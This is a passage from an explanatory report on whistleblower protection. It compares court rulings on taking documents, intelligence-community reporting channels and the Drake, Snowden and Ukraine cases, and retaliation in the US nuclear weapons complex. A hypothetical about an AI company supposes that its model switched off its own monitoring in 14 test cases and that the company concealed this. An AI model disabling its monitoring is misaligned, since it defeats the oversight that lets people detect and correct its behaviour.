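Ten years before Bashant's ruling, a federal judge in Virginia took a much stricter view in *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007). He also applied California contract law to an employee who said he was a whistleblower, but he enforced the confidentiality agreement. He wrote that the law does not let disgruntled employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full of an employer's proprietary documents" merely because the documents might help them blow the whistle. Otherwise, he thought, employees could take whatever they liked and find a legal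 justification afterwards.

In *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank*, Judge Bashant was willing to let a jury consider which documents Erhart took and why. An employee of an AI developer can't count on a judge doing the same. In *Cafasso*, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, said an exception for whistleblowers had "some merit" but declined to adopt one. It marked its 2025 ruling for Erhart "not for publication", so that ruling does not bind later courts. SB 53 protects reports but doesn't specify whether an employee may copy files to support them.

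### Disclosures to the press

American courts give much less protection to employees who go to journalists. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had fired two auditors for talking to the Seattle Post-Intelligencer. They relied on a law against corporate fraud that protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, and argued that a newspaper story may eventually lead one of these to act. The appeals court rejected this reading as "boundless" and pointed out that Congress could have listed the media. SB 53 has a similar list, so a court would probably read it the same way.

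European law gives whistleblowers more freedom to go to the press and to take documents. Under Article 21 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, an employee who follows the directive's reporting rules does not breach any duty of secrecy if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. She is also not liable for acquiring the information, unless she committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get it. According to the directive's preamble, this protection covers copying documents she may lawfully read and removing them from the office, even if her contract forbids it. A report can be lawful even if it contains trade secrets.

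The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly multinational companies' tax returns. The companies' tax arrangements were legal. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The European Court held, by twelve votes to five, that the fine violated his freedom of expression.

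The judges considered whether Halet had other effective channels, whether the documents were authentic, whether he acted in good faith, how much the public gained, how much harm he caused and how severe the penalty was. They accepted that he had harmed PwC, but thought the public interest in corporate taxation outweighed that harm. They also said that whistleblowers may reveal conduct that is legal but reprehensible. The American trade-secret immunity does not cover such disclosures. The judgment has no force in the United States, but the United Kingdom is bound by the same human rights convention, so a researcher at Google DeepMind in London could cite it. Her case might take years, since Halet's ruling came more than ten years after his disclosures.

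### Four ways to take the evidence

Suppose Ruth, who works in California, has seen a test report of 14 cases in which her company's model switched off its monitoring. The company reported none. She believes this broke SB 53 and wants to tell the state's attorney general. No court has ruled on facts like hers, so what follows is an estimate.

She could memorise the result, which breaks no rule about copying and is roughly what the judges thought Niswander should have done. But trade-secret law protects information as well as documents, so it still applies to what she memorises. The immunity should cover her if she tells the attorney general in confidence, but not if she tells a journalist. If she also remembers the report's title and location, the state's lawyers can demand it by name, though it may no longer be there.

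Copying that one report for the attorney general is riskier, but she would have a good defence. She found it while looking for something else, it directly contradicts a public statement, and the recipient can enforce the law. The company would argue that she could have told the state where to look. She would answer that somebody had already marked the report invalid and might delete it, and this would be more convincing if she had seen records disappear before. Federal anti-hacking law is probably not an obstacle, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that it does not cover people who misuse files they were allowed to open. California's computer-crime law may be broader, and BofI sued Erhart under both laws.

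How she sends the copy matters too. Emailing it to her private account first creates another copy outside the company, which the state didn't need. If she instead gives it to her own lawyer, who passes it to the attorney general, both recipients are on the immunity's list of people who may receive it.

If Ruth downloaded the whole shared drive, she would probably get useful evidence, such as messages about the supposed test fault, along with thousands of unrelated files. The company could probably dismiss her for the download. She might reasonably feel that she can't tell in advance which files will matter, but the judges in Cafasso and JDS Uniphase would not have accepted that as a justification. She might still keep her protection for writing to the attorney general if the judge treated each act separately, as Bashant did.

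Copying the model weights would be very hard to defend. The weights would not show what the company knew about its tests. If the state wanted to repeat the test, it could ask the company to run it under supervision. A thief might also steal Ruth's copy and would have a model known to switch off its own monitoring. The text of the trade-secret immunity sets no limit on the size or value of a secret, so it might cover even the weights if she gave them to an official in confidence and solely to report the violation. But the company could still fire her and sue her for breach of contract, and the immunity might not cover the copying.

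## Why have intelligence employees bypassed the lawful channels?

An employee of an American intelligence agency who discovers wrongdoing often can't describe it to an outsider without committing a crime. Since 1998 Congress has given these employees a lawful way to report wrongdoing to it without making secrets public. Some have used it, and others have gone to the press. The lawful route can be slow, it has not reliably protected the people who use it, and the officials who ultimately receive a report may already have approved what the employee is reporting. Better procedures would solve only some of these problems.

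### The route to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 covers employees and contractors of what are now 18 agencies. The stronger law that protects most other federal employees excludes them. The 1998 Act deals with an "urgent concern", which mainly means a serious problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity. Lying to Congress about such an activity also counts, as does punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern, but a disagreement about policy does not. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, sets out the procedure:

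1. The employee takes her complaint to an inspector general, either her own agency's or the one who covers the whole intelligence community.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, he sends it to the head of the agency or, if he covers the whole community, to the Director of National Intelligence.
3. The agency head or director has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
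4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees herself. She must first give notice through the inspector general and follow the agency head's or director's instructions for protecting classified material.

In either case, the complaint depends on a senior official, who must forward it or tell the employee how to deliver it. No court can review how the agency handles the complaint. While she waits, the employee may tell a committee member that she has complained and when, but not what the complaint is about.

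The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid reprisals. A 2010 law created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community and banned reprisals for complaints to that office. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), signed in October 2012, protected reports to supervisors and inspectors general about lawbreaking, gross waste or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It banned reprisals through security clearance decisions as well as dismissals. An employee who loses her case inside the agency can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review it. The agency head must consider the panel's recommendation but may reject it.

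Congress put most of these protections into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018. In 2022, after a dispute over a complaint about President Trump, it gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

### Security clearances and the Egan case

An agency can end an employee's career by revoking her security clearance, without accusing her of anything. She can't do her job without a clearance, and no other agency or defence contractor can employ her on classified work.

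The main case on security clearances, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), did not involve whistleblowing. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because the job required one. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. In 2000 a federal appeals court applied the same rule to a State Department employee who said officials had suspended his clearance because he was a whistleblower.

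A good argument for the rule is that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone will betray secrets, and judges have little basis for second-guessing it. But the rule also protects a manager who uses a clearance review to retaliate. The 2014 law forbids this and, where practicable, lets the employee keep a government job while she appeals, but she can't sue. The agency also wins if it shows that it would probably have revoked the clearance anyway, whereas SB 53 requires an AI company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

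Some employees win reprisal complaints. DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) upheld a complaint that a Navy official had recommended revoking someone's clearance in reprisal for protected disclosures.

### How often reprisal claims succeed

The worst figures come from an unfinished report by inspectors in the intelligence community inspector general's office. They examined 190 claims of reprisal at six agencies, which had upheld only one, after 742 days, according to The Daily Beast's *US intelligence shut downs damning report on whistleblower retaliation*. Whistleblower Network News' *National security whistleblowers systemic failures and broken promises exposed in leaked report* cites the same draft, dates the claims to 2010–2016 and adds that the agencies investigated only 61 of them. The office's acting head stopped the work after learning that one of the inspectors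 was himself a whistleblower, though it would have been better to have somebody else check the draft.

Recent figures are a little better. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists six reprisal investigations completed between October 2025 and March 2026. Investigators partly upheld one complaint, from an employee who said they had been denied promotion twice, and rejected the other five. Four of the six have case numbers beginning with 23, which suggests they had been open since 2023. The office was still evaluating 28 requests for outside review under PPD-19 and its successors.

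An employee deciding whether to report will look at past results, and one success in 190 claims would discourage almost anybody. The low success rate doesn't prove bias, though, because nobody knows how many of the claims deserved to succeed.

Delays are easier to measure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) that investigations of all kinds by six intelligence inspectors general averaged between 113 and 410 days, depending on the office. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2017) found that the Pentagon's inspector general had missed its deadlines in more than 83% of the civilian and contractor reprisal cases it closed between 2013 and 2015.

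### Thomas Drake

In 2001, Thomas Drake became a senior executive at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. He thought that the agency was wasting large sums on Trailblazer, a data-analysis system built by contractors, when its own staff had a cheaper one with better privacy protections. He also believed that the NSA was spying on Americans illegally. He raised these concerns with his superiors, the agency's inspector general and staff of the congressional intelligence committees. When three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in 2002, he became an important witness.

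The inspector general's report, finished in 2004, largely supported the complaint about waste. Many of the employees interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals. The report was classified, and the NSA continued Trailblazer until 2006.

Drake then began writing to a reporter at the Baltimore Sun. He says he gave her only unclassified information. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten offences, including five counts of illegally keeping defence information. His lawyers said some of the documents belonged with papers he had gathered for the inspector general. A former head of the office that oversees government classification said one of the documents should never have been classified. In June 2011, days before the trial, the government dropped all ten charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding his authorised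 use of a computer. By then he had lost his career in intelligence and was working in an Apple shop.

Prosecutors charged Drake only after he had gone to a reporter, and they charged him for keeping documents rather than for complaining, so it is too simple to say, as people often do, that he was prosecuted for using official channels. But his years of lawful complaints had not stopped the program or protected him. John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, has alleged that colleagues there gave Drake's name to the Justice Department. If Crane is right, using the official channel helped make Drake a suspect.

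### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden has said that Drake's treatment influenced him. In 2013 he was working at the NSA as a contractor for Booz Allen Hamilton when he gave journalists a huge number of classified documents. The first story revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Snowden said that official channels offered contractors no protection.

Snowden was largely right that he lacked protection, but he did have a lawful channel. The 1998 Act let contractors take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to Congress. However, PPD-19 did not mention contractors, and DeVine notes that they had no specific protection against reprisals until January 2018, so Snowden would have risked his job by reporting.

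Snowden also says he raised his concerns with several NSA colleagues and officials. In 2014 the NSA released one email, from April 2013, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute. The question came from a training course, and he made no complaint in the email. The agency said it had found no other written complaint from him. Two years later, Vice obtained internal records that also described a conversation with a compliance official, who remembered him objecting to trick questions in a test. None of this is a formal report of wrongdoing, although spoken complaints to colleagues would have left no record.

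In a bipartisan 2016 report, the House intelligence committee said it had found no evidence that Snowden tried to take his concerns to any oversight official. It also said that he had taken 1.5 million documents, a number he disputes, and that most had nothing to do with individual privacy. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, accused the committee of dishonesty and listed errors in its account of Snowden's life. Those errors damage the committee's credibility, but they don't show that Snowden complained to an oversight official.

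A complaint from Snowden would probably have achieved little. Judges on the secret surveillance court had repeatedly approved the phone-records program, and the intelligence committees knew about it. An inspector general could reasonably have told him that he had a policy disagreement rather than an urgent concern. Yet in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the program, and Congress voted the next month to end it in that form. The case reached that court only because the program had become public.

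### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

In August 2019 an intelligence employee reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, Trump's likely election opponent. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint urgent and credible within the 14 days he was allowed and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence.

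Maguire did not forward the complaint within seven days. He first asked White House lawyers whether it was protected by executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some communications from Congress, and they told him that much of it was. The Justice Department then advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president is not part of the intelligence community and his phone call was not an intelligence activity. A council of federal inspectors general repudiated that advice, according to Government Executive's *Intel and Defense IGs Reaffirm Commitment to Protecting Whistleblowers During 'Searing Time'* (2019).

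Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that a complaint existed, and Maguire sent it to the committee on 25 September, about a month after receiving it. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. The employee had used the lawful channel throughout, and it worked, but only after Atkinson, an inspector general, defied Maguire, the official he reported to, and Congress publicly fought to get the complaint. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

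The law also protected the employee's anonymity only in part. It bars an inspector general from revealing a complainant's name in most circumstances, but it doesn't bind members of Congress or journalists who learn the name.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, took much longer. It concerned an intercepted call between two foreigners about somebody close to Trump, later reported to be his son-in-law, Jared Kushner. The employee alleged that Gabbard had restricted the intelligence for political reasons and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* quotes the employee's lawyer as saying that Gabbard took a paper copy of the intelligence to the White House chief of staff and told the NSA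 to send the details only to her. The Independent's *Whistleblower complaint against Gabbard revolves around intercepted call about Kushner* reports that Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing and that some officials dismissed the intercept as gossip.

The main dates come from Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the employee, and from CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*:

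| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | The employee completed the complaint |
| 4 June | Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided that it would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether it was credible |
| 6 June | The employee asked for instructions on contacting the committees |
| 9 June | Johnson found the first allegation not credible and still could not assess the second |
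| 4 December | Christopher Fox, the new inspector general, raised the request with Gabbard |
| 30 January 2026 | Gabbard approved delivery |
| 2 February | Fox carried the complaint to Congress by hand, on the day the Wall Street Journal revealed that it existed |

Democrats said Gabbard should have sent the complaint to Congress within 21 days. She replied that this deadline applies only to complaints an inspector general has found both urgent and credible, and that nobody had told her before December that the employee wanted to go to Congress (Martina, in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*).

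Gabbard seems to be right about the time limit. The law sets no deadline for the director's instructions, as even the employee's lawyers concede. Her claim that she didn't know is harder to accept, because the inspector general's office had been asking her lawyers at least monthly since June, though they may not have told her. Fox blamed the delay on the complexity of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown and changes of staff. Gabbard's new general counsel could not read the complaint until 1 December.

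Republican committee chairmen read the complaint and agreed that it was not credible. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, said he couldn't judge because so much of it had been blacked out. *NSA Blocks Access to Tulsi Gabbard Complaint Details* (Reyner, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Gabbard's office then told congressional staff that the NSA would not share the underlying intelligence because of executive privilege. On 11 February the employee's lawyers were still waiting for instructions on how their client could brief the committees in person. Gabbard left office in June, and whether the instructions ever came does not appear to be public.

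The complaint may have had no merit, but the procedure would have been just as slow if it had been entirely true, and the official it accused controlled when Congress would see it. An agency head with a conflict of interest can return a complaint to the agency's inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, but this doesn't help when the director is the person accused.

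The employee also had reason to wonder whether the inspector general's office was independent. Whistleblower Aid cites a Washington Post report that Gabbard placed one of her advisers there in May 2025, while he still reported to her. Her press secretary said the inspector general's office had been acting politically. Fox had been a senior adviser to Gabbard before his appointment, according to her own office, ODNI. But he kept asking for the instructions and respected Johnson's ruling, although he wrote that he would probably not have found the matter urgent himself.

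### Reasons for going outside

Some employees have nobody eligible to receive their complaint. Of the seven urgent-concern complaints that the Intelligence Community Inspector General received in the six months to March 2026, two failed because the complainant did not qualify. One of the two alleged that a defence contractor was selling foreign militaries products based on top-secret information. The office referred the matter to other investigators, but the complainant had no right under the 1998 Act to take it to Congress. Congress can close gaps like this fairly easily, as it did in 2018 with the gap in contractors' protection.

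Distrust is harder to remedy, because it comes from what happened to other people. A new law may not reassure an employee who has read about Drake or about Atkinson's dismissal. Officials also dismissed Dan Meyer, who ran the intelligence community's program for protecting whistleblowers, according to POGO's *Key Intel Whistleblower Official Fired as Spy Agencies Face Oversight Crisis*. Employees may also be put off because the inspector general's office, where they have to take their secrets, helps to find leakers by coordinating cases of leaked classified information across the agencies.

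Delay leads employees to bypass the lawful channels when the danger is urgent or the official responsible may soon leave. Congress could have prevented most of the delay in the Gabbard case with a short amendment letting the inspector general issue the security instructions if the director did not do so within, say, seven days. If an agency worried that an inspector general knows less about protecting its most sensitive sources, it could write general instructions in advance.

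A deadline would not help an employee whose overseers have already approved what she objects to. Snowden's complaint would have gone to officials who knew about the phone-records program and believed it was legal. Some overseers objected to the program, including Senator Ron Wyden. He warned publicly that Americans would be shocked by how the government interpreted its surveillance powers, but he could not lawfully tell them what he meant. An employee at an AI developer can face the same obstacle if its board has approved the practice she wants to report.

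Finally, some employees bypass the channels because they want a public debate. Snowden said that the public should decide whether the government ought to have its surveillance powers. A confidential channel can't provide that debate, however fast and fair it is. The government can meet some of this demand by publishing more. In 2015 Congress required it to release significant opinions of the surveillance court, at least in summary, so that people could debate the law without learning who the targets were.

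Stronger protection might not have kept every employee in the official channels, though reformers sometimes treat all of these cases as one problem of weak protection. DeVine reasonably argues that employees who trust the official process are more likely to use it, which also keeps classified information safer. That probably holds for Drake, who tried the process for years, but Snowden might have gone to journalists even with perfect legal protection.

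### The case against unauthorised disclosure

An employee who gives secrets to the press overrules the people whose job is to decide what stays secret. In Snowden's case, those people included judges and elected legislators. Millions of Americans hold security clearances, and the government could keep very few secrets if each holder could publish whatever they thought the public should know.

An analyst may know what a program collects without knowing which attack it helped to prevent, or which foreign source a document would identify. If she reports her concern to an inspector general and is wrong, some officials waste a few weeks, but nobody can take back information that a newspaper has published.

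The danger grows with the number of documents. In 2011 WikiLeaks published about 250,000 US diplomatic cables without removing the names in them. One cable named Argaw Ashine, an Ethiopian journalist, in connection with a government source. Officials questioned him about the source, and he fled the country. Ashine had not agreed to take that risk, and people could have debated American foreign policy without knowing his name.

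Snowden took more care by giving his documents to journalists and asking them to choose what to publish. But this still left the decisions to people who could not know all the consequences, and who made mistakes. In 2014 the New York Times published a badly redacted file that exposed an NSA employee's name and an intelligence target in Iraq. Snowden himself told a Hong Kong newspaper that the NSA had hacked computers in Hong Kong and mainland China. Such hacking is ordinary work for a spy agency, and revealing it did little for Americans' privacy.

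Outsiders can't easily tell how much damage such leaks do overall. Officials say that terrorists and foreign governments changed how they communicated after Snowden's disclosures, but most of the evidence is classified, and agencies have an interest in exaggerating the harm. At the sentencing of Chelsea Manning, who had given WikiLeaks the cables, the general who led the Pentagon's review could not name anybody killed because of her disclosures. However, leaks can do damage without causing deaths, for example when an agency loses a source or its targets stop using a phone line it was monitoring.

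The argument from harm is strong against taking documents in bulk but much weaker against revealing one program that a court later found unlawful. A person can consistently think that Snowden was right to expose the collection of phone records, which a four-page court order revealed, and wrong to take most of the other documents. Judge Bashant drew a similar distinction in Charles Erhart's case against his bank.

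## What has whistleblower protection achieved in the US nuclear weapons complex?

Workers in the US nuclear weapons complex have more ways to report a danger than intelligence employees do, and some have made the government investigate serious problems. A few have won money after losing their jobs. But their employers run some of the reporting channels, and the government usually pays the employers' legal bills. In the 20 years to 2016, the government formally cited a contractor for retaliation only twice.

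The complex is a useful comparison for AI developers because private organisations do most of the work. Companies and universities maintain the country's nuclear weapons, and clean up the waste from making them, under contracts with the Department of Energy (DOE). The work is often hazardous, some of it is secret, and contractors can lose fees if they miss deadlines. Unlike most AI companies, they have a single customer, which is also their main safety regulator. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), an audit for Congress, called this arrangement unusual. An independent agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulates commercial nuclear plants, but at DOE's sites the same department is responsible for finishing projects and judging their safety.

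### The official routes

A worker who only wants a problem fixed can report it to an employee-concerns program, in person or through an anonymous hotline. DOE runs one of these programs, and many contractors run their own.

An employee who cannot settle a technical dispute with her managers can file a differing professional opinion. A temporary panel that includes people with the right expertise examines it and recommends an outcome to a decision-maker. The decision-maker can reject the recommendation only if a senior DOE official agrees, and the employee can appeal. A process like this would suit Ruth, the model evaluator in the earlier example, because people who understood the test could look at why somebody had marked it invalid. GAO described the process but did not evaluate how well it works.

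The *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), Part 708 in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a legal remedy to contractors' employees who suffer retaliation for reporting to DOE, Congress, certain other officials or their employer. Their reports can be about substantial and specific dangers as well as lawbreaking, and the rule uses the same two-step test as California's SB 53. But DOE gives the employer a copy of the complaint, including the worker's name.

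Part 708 is also weakly enforced. If a contractor ignores an order to compensate a worker, DOE may refuse to pay some of the contractor's costs or end the contract, but it doesn't have to. In 1998 a federal judge called an earlier version of the rules "a mere milquetoast of a regulation" and dismissed a whistleblower's attempt to make DOE enforce a $300,000 award.

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act lets workers take a complaint to court if the Department of Labor has not decided it within a year. Congress added this right in 2005 because the department was taking too long. The law protects reports of nuclear safety violations, but not every technical disagreement. Proskauer's *Nuclear Plant Maintenance Manager's Whistleblower Claim Was Properly Dismissed* describes a case at a commercial plant in which an appeals court refused to protect a manager's "single expression of a difference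 of opinion" about an internal report.

In 2013 Congress also created a trial program of whistleblower protections for employees of government contractors, and it made the protections permanent in December 2016. DOE's inspector general investigates these complaints, so a worker may not need a lawyer.

| Route | Who decides | What the worker can get | Time limit for complaining |
|---|---|---|---|
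| Employee-concerns program | DOE or the contractor | An investigation of the problem | – |
| Differing professional opinion | An appointed decision-maker, advised by a panel | A decision on the technical question | – |
| Part 708 | An administrative judge at DOE | Her job, back pay and legal costs | 90 days |
| Section 211 | The Department of Labor, or a court after a year | Her job, back pay and damages | 180 days |
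| The 2013 contractor law | The Secretary of Energy, or a court | Her job, back pay and legal costs, under an order she can enforce in court | 3 years |

### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium for nuclear weapons for more than 40 years. It stores about 53 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, some of which leak. DOE hired the engineering company Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass, and Bechtel hired URS to do part of the work. Some parts of the plant have to run for 40 years without maintenance, and a bad design could, in the worst case, allow an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction.

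Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer at URS, led a study of 28 technical problems with the plant. By October 2009 his team had resolved all but one, which was how to mix the waste properly in certain tanks. He wanted until September 2010 to solve it, but Bechtel wanted it closed by June and stood to lose a $6 million fee if it wasn't.

Bechtel announced that the problem was closed. Tamosaitis took a list of 50 safety and environmental concerns to a meeting and emailed consultants, hoping they would object too. Two days later, a URS manager took his badge and phone and told him to leave the site. URS moved him to a basement office furnished with cardboard boxes and plywood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015). His lawyer said Tamosaitis had no meaningful work for 15 months and that URS laid him off in 2013 (ExchangeMonitor's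 *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015)).

Much of this is Tamosaitis's side of the story. Judge Marsha Berzon (2014), in *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc*, took the background from his complaint because no court had yet held a trial.

Tamosaitis complained to the Department of Labor in July 2010 and sued in November 2011. The trial judge rejected his case, partly because he had at first named the wrong URS company and then sued less than a year after correcting the mistake. The judge also thought that only Bechtel was responsible for removing him. In November 2014 Berzon and two other appeals judges revived the claim against his employer and ruled that he had a right to a jury. They agreed that he could not sue DOE, because he had added it to his complaint less than a year before going to court.

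URS's new owner, AECOM, settled for $4.1 million in August 2015, eleven months before the trial was due to start, according to the engineering magazine ENR. The contractor admitted no wrongdoing.

Meanwhile, Tamosaitis had also gone to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal board of outside experts that advises DOE on safety at nuclear weapons sites. EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has ‘Atmosphere Adverse’ to Safety* (2011) credits him with triggering the investigation behind the board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011). The board found a "chilled atmosphere" and a "failed safety culture" at the plant. It concluded that DOE had failed to recognise the problem and had probably contributed to it.

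The board can't give DOE orders, but DOE agreed to improve the safety culture at the plant and to check whether other sites had the same weaknesses. According to ENR, Tamosaitis convinced federal officials that the plant had major design flaws, and work on it stopped in 2012. The board closed its recommendation in July 2019, saying DOE had adequately dealt with the underlying causes (ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019)).

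Tamosaitis and two former colleagues also brought a fraud case on the government's behalf. It alleged that the contractors had charged DOE for substandard materials and work at the plant, and that Bechtel had used public money for lobbying. Bechtel, URS and related companies settled the case in 2016 for $125 million (Justice Department, *United States Settles Lawsuit Against Energy Department Contractors for Knowingly Mischarging Costs*), about 30 times what Tamosaitis received for the alleged retaliation.

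### Sandra Black at Savannah River

Sandra Black ran the employee-concerns program for a contractor at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. She told GAO's auditors that senior staff had harassed and intimidated her. The contractor fired her in 2015, and she alleged in court that it was partly because she had cooperated with the auditors. GAO did not name her in its report, but she appeared at a press conference about it, according to POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*.

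Black's program seems to have worked better than most. Across the complex, GAO found only three cases in which contractors had reported their own retaliation through DOE's tracking system. All three came from one site, and at least two began with concerns that employees had brought to Black. In 2003 a Savannah River contractor reported that it had unlawfully fired an employee for raising safety issues, and it reinstated the employee. An internal program can therefore catch retaliation, but only if its manager can rule against her employer without losing her job.

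After Black left, more of the contractor's employees took their complaints to DOE instead, and one asked a DOE official, "what do you think they will do to me?"

GAO did not determine why the contractor had fired Black, and it was hardly neutral, since she had spoken to its auditors. Her personnel file might show whether managers had criticised her work before the auditors arrived. Whatever the reason, the effect on employees was much the same, because they had seen the person meant to protect them lose her job.

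### James Doyle at Los Alamos

James Doyle, a political scientist, worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. In early 2013 the journal *Survival* published his article "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?", which criticised the case for nuclear deterrence. He had written it in his own time, and a laboratory reviewer had cleared it as unclassified. After it appeared, other laboratory officials decided it contained classified information.

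Los Alamos laid Doyle off in July 2014. The lab said it lacked funding for his area of expertise and that his writing had nothing to do with the decision. Doyle believed the lab was punishing him for the article.

The article was dissent rather than whistleblowing, and Part 708 would not have protected it, because a journal's readers are not among the permitted recipients. The rules also exclude complaints whose facts include an improper disclosure of classified information by the employee. This gives classification officials a great deal of power, because they can weaken an author's legal position by deciding that his article is secret after he has published it. They could also revoke his security clearance, a decision that courts can barely review.

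But officials can have honest reasons for changing their minds. A laboratory employee may confirm something outsiders only suspect, and one reviewer may miss what another notices. A fair test would be to have a reviewer at another site judge the article without knowing who wrote it. It would also help to know whether Los Alamos had let employees who supported nuclear deterrence publish the same facts.

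Doyle's case is more relevant to secrecy than Tamosaitis's, because most of the engineering at Hanford's waste plant was not classified and Tamosaitis could argue about it fairly openly. An AI researcher whose evidence of danger is a trade secret would be closer to Doyle's position.

### What the auditors found in 2016

GAO's auditors visited Hanford, Savannah River and Los Alamos, questioned DOE's employee-concerns managers at its ten largest sites, and read 87 Part 708 case files from 2009 to 2014. The sample shows how the channels worked in practice, but it can't be used to estimate how common retaliation was across the complex.

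After the board's 2011 report, DOE had outside experts survey workers at five other sites. At four, only 60% to 70% of respondents agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation. Contractors and local DOE offices also ran surveys, but many were badly designed, and contractors sometimes judged the results generously. At the Hanford plant, the contractor drew positive conclusions when 63% to 74% of respondents said they could speak up without fear. Independent reviewers got slightly better results on a similar question, 72% to 80%, but still concluded that the area needed attention.

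Many employees did not trust the surveys to be anonymous. Some doubted it because they had to log in through a screen warning that their activity might be monitored. At Savannah River, only 18 of 97 employees completed one survey, and responses fell within hours of someone asking whether the folder that stored them was secure. DOE abandoned its first attempt to survey Hanford employees after discovering that it could link answers to names. These are some of the few direct signs that monitoring makes people at a secretive workplace less candid, although filling in a survey is much less risky than reporting a danger.

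The employee-concerns programs were often less independent than they looked. Some contractors put theirs in the human resources or legal department, which also defended the company against whistleblowers. One program manager told the auditors that her company's top lawyer had pressed her to say that safety violations she had confirmed were unsubstantiated.

Taking a concern to DOE did not always help, because DOE could pass it back to the contractor without asking the employee. DOE's manager at one site transferred 14% of concerns to contractors and referred another 26%. At another site, a contractor used a freedom-of-information request to get records of an employee's dealings with DOE, then warned staff at a meeting not to use DOE's program. Reports from the contractor's employees fell sharply. The DOE manager there told the auditors, "if I had a concern, I would not use it."

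Fear therefore reduced reports to DOE at that site and increased them at Savannah River, where employees no longer trusted the contractor's own program.

DOE issued two violation notices and one warning letter for retaliation in 20 years. This does not mean retaliation was rare, because DOE did not routinely collect cases from the Department of Labor and often couldn't act on cases that ended in settlements. In 2013, DOE officials decided they had no authority to treat retaliation as a nuclear safety violation, although DOE had done so in 2005 and 2008.

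Investigators also struggled to get evidence. In 2014 DOE's inspector general tried to find out why a contractor had fired Donna Busche, another employee at the Hanford plant. Two contractors withheld several thousand emails and other documents, mainly claiming that they were confidential legal communications. Their contracts required them to hand over even those, but DOE officials doubted that a subpoena would work, and the inspector general reached no conclusion about the firing.

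The NRC tracks allegations of retaliation as well as proven cases, because even an unproven allegation can frighten other workers. If it thinks employees at a commercial plant are afraid to speak up, it publishes a letter asking the company to assess the problem and explain how it will fix it. The NRC can therefore act without proving a manager's motive, though a few false allegations could bring a well-run plant under suspicion.

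### What the Department of Energy has changed

By May 2026, GAO counted four of its six recommendations as implemented. Since January 2017, DOE has been able to fine contractors for retaliation that concerns nuclear safety. Its enforcement staff now review Department of Labor complaints and court decisions every quarter. DOE also revised its safety policy in 2018 to cover employees' freedom to raise concerns.

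A 2019 order clarified when DOE may send a concern back to a contractor and how it must notify the employee. DOE's staff now use a checklist to make sure contractors' programs are separate from their legal and human resources departments. However, DOE still doesn't tell contractors where to put these programs, so their separation depends largely on how strictly DOE's staff apply the checklist.

GAO asked DOE to evaluate the 2013 contractor law, but DOE never completed the evaluation. DOE has also only partly met the recommendation for independent checks on whether employees feel free to speak. It carried out 11 safety-related assessments in the 2025 fiscal year and planned to publish lessons from its reviews of safety surveys in 2026.

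These are improvements on paper, but GAO's updates mostly describe rules and procedures. They do not show whether contractors punish fewer whistleblowers or whether employees trust the channels more. Repeating the 2012–2013 surveys at the same sites, with the same questions, would give some idea of whether either has changed.

### Outside experts, damages and legal bills

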